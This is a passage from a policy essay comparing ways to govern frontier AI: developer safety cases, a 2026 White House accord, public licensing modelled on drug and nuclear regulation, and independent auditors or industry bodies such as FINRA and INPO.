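3. The operator argues that it has reduced each risk as far as is reasonably practicable, and supports the argument with evidence such as calculations, test results and maintenance plans.
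4. The regulator looks for gaps, asks questions, and accepts or rejects the case.
5. The operator runs the installation as the case describes, and inspectors check that it does. If the installation changes substantially, the operator revises the case.

The operator produces all the evidence, because it knows the platform. The regulator verifies the evidence but does not rewrite a weak safety case, since the argument would then become partly its own. The regulator's acceptance of a case does not guarantee that the platform is safe, and the operator cannot use it to shift the blame.

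No accident on a British platform since Piper Alpha has killed nearly as many people. This is fairly weak evidence for safety cases, because Piper Alpha was also far worse than any earlier accident, and the government made other reforms at the same time. Safety cases can also fail. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the writers had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for so long, treated the case as paperwork, and missed design flaws that a careful one should have caught.

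### Safety cases for AI

An AI developer can follow the same method, but engineers understand its system much less well than they understand a pump. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) sorts the arguments available to a developer into four kinds. Larch's developer could argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would prevent one even if the model tried to cause it, or that the model could cause one but will not try. It could also rely on the judgement of other AI systems that have earned trust as advisers.

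The argument from inability is the simplest, because the developer mainly has to show that Larch fails at dangerous tasks when skilled testers try hard to make it succeed. Once Larch succeeds at those tasks, the argument no longer works, and the developer needs evidence about safeguards or about how Larch behaves when nobody is testing it, which is much harder to get.

Some developers have adopted safety cases. Google DeepMind announced in September 2025 that it reviews them before the external launch of models that reach certain capability thresholds, and that it would extend this to some large internal deployments. A year later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that pacing the company's progress sometimes meant not training a model, because it had to be able to make "very confident safety cases" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord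 to 'self-police' AI development*).

No regulator has the power to reject the developer's case. Outside reviewers have examined some developers' risk reports, and the EU's AI Office receives reports from companies that sign the code of practice, but developers don't need anyone outside the company to accept these reports before release. The developer both writes the case and decides whether it is good enough, roughly as Occidental's managers did with their permits.

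### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of six companies signed a two-page statement that applies the idea of developer responsibility to frontier AI. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives its title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence.

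The signatories of the Trump AI accord declared that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely" and committed to four layers of controls and audits. They included the chief executives Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, Sundar Pichai of Google and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX, also signed. Zuckerberg reportedly drafted the text, and Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*.

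The layers resemble the "three lines of defence" that many banks use to manage risk. The staff who make loans or trades are the first line, and must manage the risks they take. Risk and compliance departments, the second line, set limits and challenge the first. Internal auditors, the third line, check the other two and report to the board instead of to the managers they audit. External auditors and government supervisors are outside the three lines.

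| Layer of the accord | Nearest equivalent in a bank | Date agreed in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment | First line | Plan by 31 December, minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| An internal team checks that the controls work and that problems get fixed | Second and third lines | Team in place by 31 December |
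| An external auditor or evaluator independently assesses the controls | External auditor | Auditor hired by 31 December |
| An independent committee of the board receives reports from the others and ensures that problems get fixed | Audit or risk committee of the board | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The controls in the first layer should cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that gain unintended access to computer systems. For the second layer, the accord calls for only one internal team, where a bank has two, and it requires independence only of the external auditor and the board committee. If the engineers who built Larch's controls also staff the team that checks them, they will probably overlook the same problems in both jobs.

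Even the full banking model has a mixed record. In 2013, the UK's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded that the three lines of defence had given banks a misplaced sense of security, partly because they blurred responsibilities. Banks also have supervisors who can order them to change, and the accord has no equivalent.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it. The administration's AI task force agreed on the dates in the table with the companies in December. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that these dates are also voluntary and that none of them is a deadline for the auditors to finish their work. A board that ignored its auditor would break a promise but might not break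 the law. The promise could become enforceable if the company also wrote it into the safety framework that California's SB 53 or New York's law requires it to follow.

Rugaber and colleagues point out that the companies were already taking some of these measures or had committed to them, but the accord may still add something, because a named board committee makes it harder for directors to claim later that they did not know.

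### What 272 experts thought

Saeri and colleagues asked AI experts whom they held responsible for 24 kinds of risk. They recruited 272 people from universities, companies, governments and civil society in 37 countries, and surveyed them in three rounds between September and November 2025; 214 people completed all three. The survey used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their answers. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk.

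The researchers defined responsibility as a combination of obligation (how far an actor should take the lead in addressing a risk), capability (whether it has the skills and resources to do so) and causal influence (how far it contributes to the harm). For each risk, the experts gave each kind of actor a single score from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible).

| Actor | Responsibility ratings |
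|---|---|
| Developers of general-purpose models | Median of 4 to 5 on nearly all risks |
| Governments, regulators and standards bodies | Median of 4 to 5 on most risks |
| Deployers | Moderate to high on many risks |
| Users | Moderate at most |
| Other people affected by AI | Median of 2 to 3 on most risks |

The ratings support giving developers a large share of responsibility, but not putting them first. Governments, regulators and standards bodies scored just as high, and one participant thought these bodies had more responsibility than private companies. The survey grouped them together, so it cannot show whether the experts had regulators or standards committees in mind.

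The scale is also a poor test of prime responsibility in the nuclear sense, because experts could rate several actors as "primarily responsible" for the same risk, whereas Article 9 assigns prime responsibility to only one. And because each actor received a single score, a developer might have earned a 5 for its capability and a regulator a 5 for its obligation, even though capability and obligation are reasons for giving them different duties. Saeri and colleagues think disagreement about responsibility is largely about values, so more data would not settle it.

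### When competition rewards doing less

A developer that takes its duty seriously may lose business to one that does not. If Larch's developer spends another three months on testing, it loses customers, while most of the benefit goes to other people. Saeri and colleagues call this a collective-action problem. They fear that developers under pressure will also press governments for weaker rules, weakening both of the groups the experts rated most responsible.

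Their experts, on average, gave a 16.6% chance that competition among developers or states would cause a catastrophe (for example, more than a million deaths) by 2030. They put the chance at about 7% if companies and governments took cost-effective precautions. These estimates may be too high, since specialists in a risk often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.

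OpenAI's recent conduct suggests that developers can hold back under competition, but that outsiders can't count on them to do so. Duball recounts a *New York Times* report that the company ignored staff concerns about security months before the hack of the AI platform Hugging Face, and that executives had called for faster testing. But on 28 September 2026, the day before the accord, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns.

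Defenders of the accord reply that developers have their own reasons to be careful. Trump argued that "their companies are at stake" if something goes wrong, and that developers would police each other (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Huang denied that innovation and safety conflict.

This reply works best for harms that a company could afford to pay for. Suppose Larch's developer is worth $100 billion, and a disaster would cause $2 trillion of harm. A $2 billion precaution would cut the chance of that disaster from 1% to 0.5%, preventing $10 billion of harm on average, five times its cost. But the developer can lose at most $100 billion, so the precaution would save it only $0.5 billion on average, and it has a financial reason to skip the precaution. The larger and less reversible the harm, the less a company's fear for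 its own survival reflects what other people stand to lose.

If all six signatories to the accord take the same precautions, none falls behind the other five. They have also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards. But no Chinese developer signed, and a signatory that quietly does less than it agreed to faces no set penalty. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued in response that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks.

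Nuclear law gives supporters of prime responsibility a better reply. Nuclear operators also have commercial reasons to cut corners, so the states that wrote Article 9 left the duty with the licence holder and obliged governments to make sure the holder performs it. Under a similar arrangement for AI, the developer would still write the safety case and answer for it, but a regulator could reject the case or suspend the licence. This would meet much of the objection about competition, at least within one country. However, the case for developer responsibility would then depend on powers that AI regulators mostly lack. The accord's signatories did not rule this out. They wrote that in time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as Webindia123 reports.

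## The case for leaving the decisive judgements to public authorities

A developer with prime responsibility for Larch still has to know how safe Larch must be. Suppose its engineers estimate a 1 in 2,000 chance each year that someone will use Larch to kill 50 or more people. They are probably the best people to judge whether the estimate is sound, but knowing how the model works gives them no special authority to decide whether the public should live with that risk. Most of the people who could die are not the developer's customers and can't avoid the danger by declining to use Larch.

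Supporters of public control want publicly accountable bodies to decide which systems are dangerous, how much risk is acceptable and whether a particular system may go ahead. Developers would still design and run their models and produce the evidence for these decisions. Voters can remove a government that accepts too much risk, or too little, but they cannot remove a company's board.

Public authorities already make such judgements. In 2001 Britain's Health and Safety Executive proposed treating a major industrial site as intolerable if it had more than a 1 in 5,000 chance each year of an accident killing 50 or more people. Larch would fail that test. New York's AI law, by contrast, lets the developer set the limit.

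No calculation can produce such a limit. In 1990 Parliament prohibited research on human embryos beyond 14 days, as a committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock had recommended, and created an authority to license the research. The 14-day limit could not have been derived from biology alone. Baroness Harding, a Conservative peer, proposed a similar commission for AI in a House of Lords debate in June 2026 (Hansard, 2026).

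Technical and political judgements are harder to separate for AI. Nobody has decades of accident data to estimate how often a model like Larch causes a disaster, so a limit would probably have to refer to capabilities instead, such as how much a model helps a novice make a pathogen. Politicians would need experts to tell them which capabilities matter.

### The Commons committee's ten gaps

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee applies this view to Britain in its report *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026. It says that decisions about which risks society should accept "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament", with advice from researchers. The committee opened its inquiry by hearing from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns, then questioned four AI companies about that evidence.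 It found ten gaps in the UK's arrangements.

| What the UK lacks | Duty most affected |
|---|---|
| Definitions of acceptable harm and risk thresholds | Classification |
| Statutory powers of access to models | Verification |
| Independent verification of safety claims | Verification |
| Sufficient controls on training, containment and internal deployment | Operation |
| Safety evidence before release | Evidence |
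| Mandatory incident reporting | Correction |
| Powers to restrict or halt deployment | Correction |
| Sufficient safeguards for irreversible release | Design and correction |
| Adequate liability and redress | Answering for harm afterwards |
| Sufficient protection for whistleblowers | Evidence |

The committee recommends measures to close each gap. On access, it praises the AI Security Institute but points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see a model before release, or that a company will act when the institute's assessment differs from its own. In 2024, another committee of MPs found that some developers had not let the institute test their models before release (Rowe, *MPs on AI*).

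Closing only one of these gaps would achieve little. Suppose the institute had a right to test Larch but Parliament had set no risk threshold. Testers might find that Larch gave useful help with a pathogen in one of 20 attempts, but they would have no basis for calling that too much. If Parliament set a threshold but didn't require evidence before release, officials might not discover that Larch had crossed it until the public already had the model.

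The committee also thinks Britain may need a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. The duty could cover dangers that no official had thought to list, and a developer could not satisfy it merely by following a weak framework of its own. It would be compatible with prime responsibility. But such a general duty is hard to enforce until something has gone wrong, so for irreversible harm it would need to be combined with evidence that a regulator can examine in advance.

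The committee does not expect any single approach to be enough. Alongside the duty to prevent harm, it suggests targeted rules for known risks, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models and an international convention. It also acknowledges that American and Chinese firms, outside the UK's jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. Britain could refuse Larch permission to operate in the country, but could not stop its release elsewhere.

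### The British government's response

The government normally has two months to reply to a select committee, so its formal response is due in January 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham gave a partial answer on 30 November, when he told senior MPs that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public" (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He proposed that people should be able to control AI, that developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, that independent experts, perhaps working inside the companies, should check how developers manage risks, and that AI should serve the public good. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, told him that these principles echoed its report (Byrne, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026).

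But the statement asks companies to be open and offers them the institute's help with testing. It announces no legal right of access or requirement for approval. The bill it promises to pass concerns the cyber defences of essential services, data centres and IT providers. Burnham has therefore accepted the committee's principle but not yet the powers needed to apply it.

In the June debate, Lord Watson, a Labour peer, complained that the government had promised in 2024 to introduce binding rules for developers of the most powerful models and still had not done so. In September the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Byrne that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". More than 70 MPs and peers had supported a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, but the government rejected it that same month (Stan, 2026, *70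 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

### Prior approval for medicines

Drug regulation shows how a public authority can require permission before a dangerous product goes on sale. Under a 1938 US law, a company had to send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug was safe, but could start selling it after 60 days unless the agency objected. In September 1960 the Merrell company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in West Germany. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, thought the safety data were inadequate and kept asking for more, which restarted the 60 days each time. The application was still pending in November 1961, when the German manufacturer withdrew the drug because it was causing severe birth defects. Thalidomide harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide. The FDA counted 17 in the US, where Merrell had given samples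 to doctors as part of its research.

The US had avoided a much larger disaster mainly because one reviewer was stubborn. In 1962 Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, which barred companies from selling a new drug until the FDA had actively approved it. The amendments also required companies to show in well-controlled studies that the drug worked.

The drug company bears the burden of proof. It pays for the trials and tells the FDA about them before they start. The agency can halt them. Trials usually begin with a few dozen people and expand only if the early results are good enough. FDA reviewers then examine the data and decide whether the benefits justify the risks for a particular use. If the evidence is inconclusive, the drug stays off the market.

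After approval, the company must still report adverse reactions, and the FDA can withdraw its approval. Both are necessary because trials before approval miss some dangers. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, for example, and Merck withdrew it in 2004 after a later trial linked long-term use to heart attacks and strokes.

As with drugs, a regulator could put the burden of proof on Larch's developer and approve Larch for some uses but not others. But drug trials reveal dangers by exposing a few volunteers to them, and nobody can run a small trial of a mass-casualty attack, so the evidence about Larch would have to be more indirect. An unapproved drug also harms hardly anyone while it stays in the company's laboratory, whereas Larch could cause harm before it is sold, so approval at the point of sale could come too late.

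### Proposals to license frontier AI

A licensing law for AI would make some activity illegal until a public authority permitted it. AI companies have sometimes supported the idea. In May 2023 Sam Altman urged the US Senate to create an agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability and could take the licence away. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous".

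The most demanding current proposal is the Ban Superintelligence Act, promoted by US representatives Greg Casar and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Senator Bernie Sanders. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, reports that companies would need permits from a new Department of Artificial Intelligence to work on "advanced" AI. The department's secretary would define "advanced", could change the definition as technology advanced, and would have full access to the companies' digital and physical infrastructure. The worst violations could bring 20 years in prison. Because the permit would cover development, the secretary could act before a dangerous model existed. But the power to define "advanced" would give one political appointee great discretion over an entire industry.

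Senate negotiators have considered a weaker arrangement. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, their draft would create a duty of care for AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. A power to block is closer to the 1938 drug law than the 1962 one, because the developer can go ahead if officials are slow, short of staff or unsure, whereas a licensing rule would make it wait.

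President Trump's executive order of June 2026 set up voluntary security assessments and explicitly ruled out mandatory licences before deployment, according to Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*. Mills reports that in the same month the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed export licences for its Mythos and Fable models, after researchers had found ways around their safeguards. The administration was therefore willing to require permission for exporting models but not for releasing them domestically.

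Other proposals would create a regulator without necessarily requiring licences. iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator* reports that Australia's government proposed one after an AI agent accessed a Medicare data portal. In Britain, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) criticises the lack of a single body to coordinate the many regulators that deal with some harms from AI. Woollacott's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (2026) reports that the committee wants a new oversight body "with teeth" that covers the whole AI supply chain.

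### Why the US split its nuclear agency

Giving these decisions to the state does not help much if the state wants the technology approved. From 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had to both encourage civilian nuclear power and regulate its safety. By the early 1970s critics doubted that it could do both. At public hearings on emergency cooling systems, some of the government's own experts testified that the AEC had paid too little attention to their doubts that the systems would work.

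In 1974 Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission, giving licensing and safety to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and research and development to another agency. Congress was concerned about safety, but the oil crisis had also made it want a stronger energy research programme. Britain also gave offshore safety to a separate regulator after the Piper Alpha disaster.

Governments that promote AI have a similar conflict. According to the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), Narayan told MPs in July that one of his first acts as minister was to negotiate for 100,000 AI chips to come to Britain, and that official support for "AI growth zones" had helped bring in more than £28 billion of private investment. He also speaks for the government on AI safety. Burnham's new Cabinet committee is likewise responsible for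 both pursuing AI's opportunities and managing its dangers.

In evidence to the human rights committee, published in a UK Parliament transcript, Narayan argues that adoption and safety support each other because people will use AI only if they trust it. Byrne's committee largely agrees. The argument is a good one for frequent, visible failures, but a rare catastrophe would not reduce trust until it happened. Until then, a minister could gain more from a new data centre than from refusing its owner permission to release a model.

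The AEC's example suggests that whoever approves models should not report to the minister who courts their developers. Lord Tarassenko, a crossbench peer, has proposed making the AI Security Institute an independent statutory body, partly because a future government could otherwise close it overnight. Such independence is compatible with democratic control if Parliament sets the acceptable level of risk and the regulator applies it to particular models.

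Separation does not guarantee good regulation. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a presidential commission found that the new nuclear regulator still had some of the AEC's promotional attitudes. More recently, critics have said the regulator is too cautious because it gets the blame for accidents but little credit for clean electricity. In 2024 Congress told it to revise its mission statement so that licensing would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy.

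### What opponents of licensing argue

Lord Young, a Conservative peer, told the Lords that more regulation was the last thing one of Britain's few growing industries needed. He argued that companies already have a commercial incentive to be safe, and gave the example of Anthropic voluntarily sending its Mythos model to the AI Security Institute for testing. He said heavy rules would put Britain at a disadvantage and favour "well-resourced incumbents" over "scrappy upstarts". Lord Harper, also a Conservative, supports a short law that gives existing regulators common principles, but he does not support a single AI regulator. He fears that AI would have moved on by the time a larger law was ready.

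Lord Watson drew the opposite conclusion from Mythos. Anthropic did not release it to the public, but a company more interested in profit might have. One careful decision does not show that the incentive is strong enough for every developer. On competitiveness, Lord Black, another Conservative, pointed to Google. It had promised publishers more control over their work worldwide as Britain's competition authority introduced binding rules for search. Google had not left the country, though those rules are much milder than a licence.

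The institute has shown that a public body can test frontier models, and it was the only government organisation outside the US to receive Mythos for testing at its first, limited release. Some opponents doubt that officials know enough to decide. Byrne's committee shares part of this concern and thinks the government must be able to recruit the right people. A regulator needs to know enough to recognise weak evidence, but it does not have to match the developer's knowledge of every detail. The burden of proof helps, because the developer has to remove the regulator's doubts.

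Delay is a more serious problem. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman found that the number of new drugs reaching the US market each year had fallen by more than half after the 1962 law. He concluded that the law harmed patients more than it helped them, though other economists attributed part of the fall to causes besides the law. A regulator also has a reason to be slow, because the public can identify the victims of a bad drug more easily than the patients who died waiting for a good one.

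Slow decisions do more harm in AI because models improve quickly. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026) reports the institute's finding that the length of cyber tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. At that rate, that length would quadruple during a ten-month review, the FDA's usual target for a standard application. Larch might be obsolete before it was approved, and defenders would have gone without it.

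Deadlines can speed up reviews, but they have risks. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in 2008 that drugs the FDA approved just before its deadlines were more likely to have safety problems later. It may be better to reserve full reviews for models that cross a capability threshold and to start examining those models during training.

Another danger is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry instead of the public. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A company can gain a lot from one favourable decision, while the loss is spread over so many people that few of them will fight it. Before the Fukushima disaster of 2011, Japan's nuclear regulator was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. A parliamentary commission later blamed the disaster on collusion between the government,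 the regulator and the plant's operator.

In 2024 a House of Lords committee warned of a "real and growing" risk of capture in AI, according to the technology law society SCL. The committee recommended stronger governance and transparency in the responsible department and the AI institute, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. A recent dispute shows how close government and industry are. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, accepted a senior role at Anthropic while intending to remain chair of ARIA, a public research funder. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, called this a clear conflict of interest. She does not allege in her letter that the conflict influenced any decision.

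Voluntary arrangements are also open to capture. An institute that needs a developer's goodwill to see its next model has a reason to avoid offending the developer, and a legal right of access would remove that reason. Requiring officials to wait before joining the companies they regulate, and regulators to publish their reasons for each approval, would reduce the danger further.

Lord Young's concern about small companies also has some support from medicine. Lacy Glenn Thomas found in 1990 that FDA regulation had reduced the research productivity of small drug companies, while larger ones gained from weaker competition. If a licence application for an AI model cost $20 million, that would be 0.2% of annual revenue for a company earning $10 billion, but 20% for one earning $100 million. Supporters of regulation reply that markets can become concentrated without it. In a December 2025 debate,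 a parliamentarian who had once worked for the communications regulator Ofcom observed that large companies had taken over much of the lightly regulated internet, according to Westminster Brief.

In 2023 the AI researcher Jeremy Howard made a broader version of the objection, arguing that strict licensing would concentrate a powerful technology in the hands of governments and a few companies. He preferred to regulate how people use AI. Rules on use can work well for a hiring tool, but they are unlikely to deter someone planning a mass killing. Still, the concentration Howard warned of may itself be hard to reverse. New York's revenue threshold is one way to limit the burden on small companies, but a small company that trained a model as capable as Larch would create the same danger.

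## The case for independent auditors and industry bodies

A regulator that could refuse Larch a licence would need staff able to judge the evidence, but AI companies can usually pay such people much more than governments can. Many qualified people already work for developers, and a developer cannot assess its own work impartially. Supporters of independent checking therefore want specialist organisations, separate from both developers and regulators, to do most of the verification under the supervision of a public authority.

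The government would still decide how much risk is acceptable, and the developer would still write the safety case. The specialists would examine that case, and they could hire staff at market salaries and change their methods within weeks. Because they would see the work of several developers, they would notice if Larch's developer skipped a test that all its rivals run. They could also read material that a company cannot publish. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper led by the AI auditing institute AVERI, argues that public transparency is not enough because many safety and security details are legitimately confidential and hard for non-experts to interpret.

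Private bodies may also be less exposed to party politics. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standard-setting and auditing to a regulator that the White House controls.

An auditor's independence depends on who hires it, pays it and can dismiss it. The three main designs differ on all of these.

| | Audit required by law (Illinois) | Licensed private regulators | Single industry body (FINRA) |
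|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the checker | Developer | Developer, from a licensed list | The body assigns its own staff |
| Who pays | Developer | Developer | All member firms, through fees |
| Who accredits it | Nobody | Government | Government |
| Who can dismiss it | Developer | Developer can switch, government can withdraw the licence | Government, but not the firm under inspection |
| Who writes the rules it applies | Mostly the developer | Government sets the goals, private regulator writes the rules | The body, with government approval |

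### The audit clause in Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires each large frontier developer, from 1 January 2028, to hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with Section 10. The duties in that section are much like New York's and include publishing a safety framework and following it. A company that becomes a large frontier developer later has 90 days to start. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority.

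*Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) says the audits confirm that companies comply with "their own standards", so the auditor does not have to decide whether a model is safe. Larch is too small for the Illinois law, but suppose a larger successor falls under it. Its developer's framework promises a test for help with pathogens every six months, and allows release if fewer than 5% of attempts succeed. The auditor can report a missed test, but the law gives it no basis for failing the developer for setting the limit too high.

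The clause's two main rules on independence are that neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and that payment may not depend on the audit's results. But the developer can change auditors the next year without giving a reason, and the clause sets no waiting period before a firm that has recently advised the developer can audit it. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting frontier safety experts, but no public body accredits it.

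Auditors can see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including the unredacted versions of documents the developer published with redactions. The developer may require them to read these on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. The clause does not mention a right to run new tests on the model.

The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. Those officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer may still redact it, for example to protect trade secrets, so they may never read the most important passage. If a developer skips the audit or breaks its own framework, the attorney general can seek penalties as large as New York's. The clause does not let the auditor delay a release, nor does it require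 the developer to accept the auditor's recommendations.

### AVERI's levels of assurance

Fortune (2026) reports that Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched AVERI in January 2026 to push for external audits. The institute's paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels. AAL-1 consists of audits of particular systems over a limited time, while AAL-4 involves continuous verification that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

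The levels describe how much confidence an audit deserves, not how safe the model is, so an AAL-4 audit could establish with great confidence that Larch is dangerous. Such a scale would still be useful, because "audited" can describe both two days of reading documents and a year inside the company. The Illinois audit would probably rank near the bottom, since it happens once a year and the developer can limit what the auditors take away.

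AVERI's *Frontier AI Auditing* also recommends that auditors look beyond the model itself and examine internal deployment, information security and how a company makes safety decisions. An auditor who tested only the public version of Larch would miss an engineer's unanswered warning about the version already running inside the company.

### Private regulators that compete for clients

In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, proposed giving private organisations more responsibility than auditors have. Their system would work as follows:

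1. The government sets the results it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars.
2. Private organisations develop ways to achieve those results and apply for a licence to regulate.
3. The law requires each AI company to buy the services of a licensed regulator, which the company chooses and pays.
4. The private regulator writes detailed rules for its clients and monitors them.
5. The government checks the private regulators and withdraws the licence of any that fails to deliver the results.

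Competition gives private regulators a reason to find cheaper and better methods, such as software that monitors a model continuously, but also a reason to be lenient, since a company can switch to another regulator. In Hadfield and Clark's design, the threat of losing the licence is supposed to prevent leniency.

That threat works well for car crashes, which happen often enough to measure, but much less well for rare catastrophes. Suppose the clients of a lax private regulator have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and those of a strict one have a 0.1% chance. After five years, the lax regulator has a 95% chance of a clean record, and the strict one has a 99.5% chance. The government could hardly tell them apart by results, so it would have to examine their methods, which takes much of the expertise that the design was meant to spare it.

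Fathom, a US nonprofit, promotes a related design in which a state would license independent verification organisations (IVOs) and developers could volunteer for verification. The main incentive in the 2025 draft of California's SB 813, which Fathom backed, was some legal protection for certified developers in lawsuits over harm.

The laws that states passed in 2026 are more preparatory. According to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, SB 813 now calls for a California agency to convene working groups on standards and procedures for IVOs. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors and bans anyone not on it from offering or conducting AI audits. Virginia has told a legislative commission to recommend how to license IVOs. Illinois has no register of auditors, but unlike California, it requires frontier developers to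 hire an auditor.

### How FINRA works

US brokers have a single industry body, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which the federal Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises. FINRA is a private nonprofit funded by its members' fees. It writes and enforces rules, licenses securities professionals, monitors for market manipulation and resolves disputes, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026).

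FINRA's power comes from public law. A brokerage firm that deals with the public generally has to join, so it cannot avoid strict oversight by leaving. FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a member. The SEC approves most of FINRA's rules and can change them, hears appeals against its penalties, and can remove its directors for serious failures. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably cannot expel a firm until the SEC has had a chance to review the decision. An AI body that could keep a developer off the market would probably need a similar public check.

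FINRA also has more than 3,000 member firms, so it doesn't depend on the goodwill of any one of them. If three developers funded an AI body equally and were free to leave, any one of them could threaten to cut the body's budget by a third.

### From a supervised body to a private one

Thomas (2026) says he proposed a FINRA for AI in April 2026 and that Google adopted the structure in June. The idea drew much more attention on 14 July, when Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, published an essay calling for a US-led standards body. According to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a board of independent technical experts would review models, industry would fund the body, and the federal government would oversee it. The body would also work with US national laboratories on tests for cyber and biological dangers.

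Under Demis Hassabis's proposed AI watchdog, developers would at first share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). If tests revealed major risks, the watchdog could coordinate a slowdown in development, according to Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026). Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei preferred a stronger body, a federal agency that could block a model from the start.

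Supporters think a FINRA-style body could act faster than federal rulemaking. Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) makes this case but also mentions the criticism that such bodies are opaque and unaccountable. The usual answer to that criticism is public supervision, which the current plan by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic leaves out. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, cites a report by *The Information* that the three companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order to provide it failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. They now plan to launch the authority on their own by early 2027. It would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents and would certify outside auditors, but nobody has set out how it would enforce the standards.

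Without a supervisor, the authority would also have trouble coordinating a slowdown. Competitors who agree to delay their products risk breaking antitrust law. In 1975 the Supreme Court protected the New York Stock Exchange's fixed commissions from an antitrust claim because the SEC supervised them. The planned authority could not use that defence. It also could not count on every developer joining. Gold (2026) reports in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* that Mark Zuckerberg advised President Trump against the idea.

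### Why INPO worked

The nuclear industry is the best-known example of companies successfully policing one another. In December 1979, nine months after the Three Mile Island accident, US nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The utilities pay for it and sit on its board. About every two years, a team of INPO staff and experienced people from other plants spends weeks at each site, watches the plant's employees work and scores the plant from 1 (best) to 5. INPO keeps its reports confidential, but the industry's chief executives learn one another's scores. The utilities' mutual insurer requires INPO membership and charges lower premiums to plants with good scores.

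Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor per year in 1980 to fewer than two by the early 1990s. INPO probably deserves part of the credit, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also tightened its rules after the accident. Both organisations have missed serious problems. In 2002, for example, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid.

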